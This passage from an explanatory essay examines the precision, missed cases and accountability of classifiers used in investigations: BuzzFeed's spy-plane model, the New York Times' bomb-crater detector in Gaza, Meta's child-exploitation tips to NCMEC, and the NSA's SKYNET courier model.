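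The reporters could not settle every candidate this way. A Florida sheriff's office would neither confirm nor deny that it owned one of the planes, and refused a request for documents. The SRT Group said its plane tested wireless equipment and collected no data on anyone. The article doesn't say how many candidates the reporters checked or what share they confirmed, so readers can't calculate the classifier's precision from it.

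The number of planes the classifier missed is easier to estimate here than usual. An earlier BuzzFeed News article reported that some two dozen FBI planes and more than 130 DHS planes never appeared on Flightradar24. If about 100 did appear, even a perfect classifier could have found only about 40% of the two agencies' known planes. In 2014, the Drug Enforcement Administration had also asked aviation officials to remove 95 of its aircraft from the data that such websites receive. Some of these aircraft still appeared on ADS-B Exchange, which collects data from enthusiasts' own antennas and does not apply the official list of blocked aircraft. Adding a second source of data may therefore have helped find more planes than improving the model would have.

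### Craters in south Gaza

In December 2023, The New York Times' *Visual Evidence Shows Israel Dropped 2,000-Pound Bombs Where It Ordered Gaza’s Civilians* examined the first six weeks of the war in Gaza. Israel had told more than a million people to move south for their safety. The reporters searched satellite images for craters to find out whether the Israeli military was dropping some of its largest bombs there.

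The Times team used an object detector, which marks where something appears in an image. Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024) explains that the team trained it on a commercial platform, Picterra, by selecting craters by hand in satellite images. The platform also supplied the computing power, since a single satellite image can take up more than a gigabyte. Unlike the BuzzFeed reporters, the Times team didn't have to choose measurements in advance, because the detector learned what a crater looks like from those examples.

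The tool found more than 1,600 possible craters, and the reporters looked at every one, which would take about 53 hours at two minutes each. They rejected shadows, water towers and bodies of water, as well as real craters from an earlier conflict. The older craters were correct detections that didn't help answer the reporters' question, like the security alarms that analysts called "benign triggers".

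The reporters then measured the remaining craters and kept those about 40 feet or more across. Experts told them that typically only 2,000-pound bombs leave craters that large. They counted 208, including some from drone footage, so at most 13% of the candidates were in the final count. The detector's precision at finding craters was probably much higher, because the reporters also removed real craters that were too small.

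People could check the crater in the image, but they inferred the type of bomb from its size. In a separate analysis, Qiblawi, Goodwin and colleagues at CNN, working with the AI company Synthetaic, found more than 500 craters over 12 metres wide in Gaza during the first month of the war. This makes it less likely that the Times result was peculiar to one detector. But both counts rely on the same link between crater size and bomb weight, and they cover different areas and periods, so the CNN figure doesn't confirm the Times count of 208.

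The Times count is also likely to be too low. The reporters had no suitable images for parts of south Gaza, and a 2,000-pound bomb may leave no crater, depending on the target, the fuse and the soil. The detector may also have missed some craters, and the Times gives no estimate of how many. An undercount matters less here than it would for a warning system, because 208 confirmed craters can support the Times's claim that Israel routinely used such bombs in the area, even if there were many more.

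### Tips that investigators called "junk"

Meta reports the apparent child sexual exploitation it finds on its platforms to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit. NCMEC's CyberTipline receives reports from many companies and passes them to police around the world. In February 2026, US child-abuse investigators testified that many of the tips they received from Meta were "junk".

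The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Nearly 11 million came from Meta, The Washington Times (2026) reported, which is about 30,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each of Meta's reports would take about 1,000 people working full time, though much of that work would fall to police outside the United States.

Only some useless tips are a classifier's fault. NCMEC complained that Discord had reported images of adults and of animal abuse as child exploitation, which are classification errors. It also complained that Discord's reports frequently left out locations or account information. Without those details, police can't easily find the person responsible, even if the report describes a real crime.

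At the same time, the REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. NCMEC recorded a 323% rise in reports of child sex trafficking. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) cites NCMEC's view that much of the increase in the first half of 2025 reflected the new requirement. A message that might be enticement is also harder to judge than an illegal image, so the average tip could have become less useful even if Meta's models had not changed.

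Changes in European law have had an even clearer effect on the number of reports. From December 2020, EU rules temporarily stopped companies from searching voluntarily for abuse material. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) says that reports for EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed searching again. Abuse itself is very unlikely to have fallen by anything like that amount. The exemption ended on 3 April 2026, so total reports may fall this year for reasons unrelated to classifier accuracy.

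In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta said it reports apparent exploitation as the law requires. It acknowledged that in many countries, reports "can outpace law enforcement capacity to assess and act on those reports". It also said it resolved more than 9,000 emergency requests from US authorities in 2024, in an average of 67 minutes. Fast responses help police who already have a case, but they are little evidence of the quality of the tips Meta sends.

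The Pioneer's *Meta deploys AI tools to curb child abuse ads* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026, and that Meta found over 97% of them before anyone reported them. The 97% figure measures neither recall nor precision, because the total leaves out content that neither Meta nor its users found, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 33.2 million decisions were correct.

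Companies also have an incentive to send weak tips. A company that fails to report can face a fine, while police do most of the work a useless report creates. By the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, the company should therefore set a very low threshold for reporting, even if its classifier is excellent. The testimony is good evidence that police have a problem but weak evidence about its cause. To find out how much of the problem comes from the classifier, investigators could take a random sample of tips and record whether each one described a crime, whether it contained enough information to act on, and how Meta found it.

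### SKYNET's seven couriers

SKYNET scored mobile phones in Pakistan by how closely their use resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), an internal presentation from June 2012 that The Intercept later published, describes how the agency tested it. The agency had records on about 55 million phone identifiers, which it called selectors, and computed 80 features of their calls and travel. They belonged to fewer than 55 million people, because one person can have several phones or SIM cards.

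The analysts had only seven known couriers. They left out one at a time, trained a model on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the missing one. For comparison, they used 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a target. Their first model measured the distance from the average courier. They then tried a random forest, and finally added more training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

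The presentation gives a "false alarm rate" for each model at the threshold where it missed half the couriers. This is the false-positive rate, so multiplying it by 55 million gives the expected number of wrong flags:

| Model | False-positive rate | Expected wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
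| Random forest, with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Even at the last rate, the best model would have low precision. If 200 of the selectors belonged to couriers, it would find 100 of them among 4,500 flags, a precision of about 2%. At the 0.18% rate, precision would be about 0.1%.

Even these estimates are uncertain. A rate of 0.008% corresponds to eight of the 100,000 random selectors, a count that could easily occur by chance if the true rate implied anywhere from 1,900 to 8,700 wrong flags. The threshold is even more uncertain, because "half" of seven couriers means three or four, which is compatible with a true recall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

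Another measure in the presentation suggests that the extra examples didn't help in every respect. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so higher is better. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when the analysts added the examples. With seven couriers, one in second place and six far down the list would give about 1/14.

The analysts also ran the model on all 55 million selectors and looked at the top 500. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of these (they were "tasked"), compared with 0.64 expected by chance. The presentation calls this a sign that they were "on the right track". The result is some evidence that the model found phones of interest to the agency, but monitoring a phone doesn't prove its owner is a courier. The chance figure implies that the NSA was already monitoring about 0.13% of the selectors, or about 70,000 if that rate applies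 to all 55 million.

A simpler explanation may be that the model found phones it had trained on. The added training examples came from intelligence reports, so the NSA was probably already monitoring many of those phones. The presentation doesn't mention removing them from the list.

Patrick Ball, research director at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made a similar criticism. He told SC Magazine, for its article *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, that random forests are a good method, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

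### The journalist at the top of a list

The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore was a phone that the NSA thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and he travelled for work to meet people with links to armed groups, so his phone might have looked like a courier's.

The presentation describes him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. The slide appears to give him a number from a US database of suspected terrorists. If so, the analysts were comparing the score with an existing suspicion, which could rest on the same contacts and travel. The BuzzFeed reporters could look for paperwork unrelated to flight paths, but two government records based on the same behaviour can easily contain the same mistake.

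The random comparison phones were also too easy a test for false positives, because most people in Pakistan don't regularly travel between the places where couriers go. The false positives would probably be concentrated among those who do, such as journalists, traders and lorry drivers. A test on a few hundred of them would have been far more informative than another 100,000 random phones.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

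Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) summarised a report by the technology site Ars Technica that the NSA's method might have led it to mislabel thousands of innocent Pakistanis. The tested threshold would produce 4,400 false flags, which is consistent with that claim. But an analyst who reads only the top 500 results doesn't have to act on all of those flags, and nobody has shown that the agency used that threshold to make a list of targets.

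Another presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists the courier models alongside many other ways to find suspicious phones, such as looking for frequent SIM card changes or airport visits. It also has the heading "Analytic Triage" and appears to describe analysts selecting results for further use, which would make the score one lead among several. Jim Treinen, of the security company ProtectWise, likewise told SC Magazine that the algorithm was probably advisory and that he expected, or at least hoped, that human analysts made the final decisions.

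Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets by itself, but argues that its score could still matter a great deal if officials gave it too much weight. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the US Defense Department's manual at the time rejected this legal presumption. The article also cites records in which US officials classed the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". Such records would make it very hard to find out later whether a wrong score had contributed to a death.

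The headlines claimed more than the public evidence supports. The NSA built and tested the model, but its tests were too weak to justify acting against anyone on a score alone. The documents don't establish that a score ever led to a strike. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that the agency may have refined or abandoned the model after the presentation.

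### Who can contest a flag

When BuzzFeed's model wrongly flagged a skydiving plane, the reporters lost some time, and the skydivers probably never knew about the mistake. Companies identified through a flag could reply before publication. The SRT Group complained that BuzzFeed might "mischaracterize" it, and the article includes its explanation. Readers could also object after publication. The published version carries a correction about which side of Fort Lauderdale the company's headquarters is on.

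The Times could also put its findings to the Israeli military, which said it would look into such questions "at a later stage". Anyone with similar satellite images can examine the same places. In both investigations, the people who chose the threshold also did most of the work of dealing with false positives, so they had good reason to keep their number manageable.

Meta chooses the threshold, while NCMEC and the police deal with the results. A wrongly reported user may learn about the report only after losing an account or hearing from the police. If investigators spend time on useless tips, a child in a real case waits longer for help and cannot know which flag caused the delay.

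Zaidan learned about his score only through a leak. According to Courthouse News, Al Jazeera moved him from Islamabad to its headquarters in Qatar after news reports about him. He sued the US government, but in 2018 a federal judge ruled that he had no standing, meaning he had not shown an injury the court could consider. He had not identified anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had targeted, and the judge regarded a link between SKYNET and an alleged "kill list" as speculation. To show the link, Zaidan would probably have needed secret records that he could not see.

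His fellow plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had survived five strikes in Syria, got further but also lost. His case didn't depend on SKYNET. According to Reprieve, a human rights organisation, the government later blocked the case by invoking state secrets. An appeals court then dismissed it for lack of standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

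Even a secret list can allow more scrutiny than this. In 2019 an airline stopped Saad Bin Khalid from boarding a flight to the United States, and he applied to an official redress programme. According to Henderson (2026), a judge on the same appeals court, the inquiry confirmed that he was on the No Fly List, and he went to court to challenge his listing. That process is slow and may not succeed, but Khalid could at least find out that he had been flagged and contest it.

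### The investigations nobody writes about

Published accounts overrepresent successes because newsrooms rarely write about a classifier that found nothing, and prize-winning work is an even more favourable sample. *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*, in The Decoder, reports that five winners and three finalists disclosed using AI in 2026. *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, from the Online Journalism Awards, says that one of the paper's tools has supported dozens of investigations. Neither figure gives a success rate, because nobody has counted the projects in which reporters tried similar tools and gave up.

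The public record on intelligence agencies has a different bias. Agencies may keep their successes secret to protect a method, while a leak or a lawsuit is more likely to expose a failure. SKYNET could therefore be unrepresentative of the NSA's tools in ways that outsiders can't judge.

Even in successful investigations, the number of relevant records a classifier missed is usually unknown. For the Pulitzer-winning series "Missing in Chicago", 200 volunteers labelled police misconduct files to train a classifier called Judy, which found 54 allegations related to missing people in records from 2011 to 2015. These allegations helped the reporters decide where to look, but Nieman Lab's account doesn't give the number that Judy missed.

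It is also hard to tell how much the model helped. Ishaan Jhaveri, of the Times team, told Nieman Lab that a manual search would have taken long enough to distract from other work. That is plausible for satellite images of a large area, but the team could have measured the time saved by searching a few randomly chosen areas by hand. This would also have shown how many craters the detector missed.

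The case for machine learning is less obvious with the planes. Peter Aldhous, the BuzzFeed reporter behind the project, told GIJN that there are probably "relatively few circumstances" in which reporters need machine learning, mainly when they have a classification task. He had one, but one feature, turning rate, mattered most. A reporter could have sorted the 20,000 planes by turning rate in a spreadsheet and checked them from the top. If the first hundred had included nearly as many spy planes as the random forest's top hundred, the random forest would have added little.
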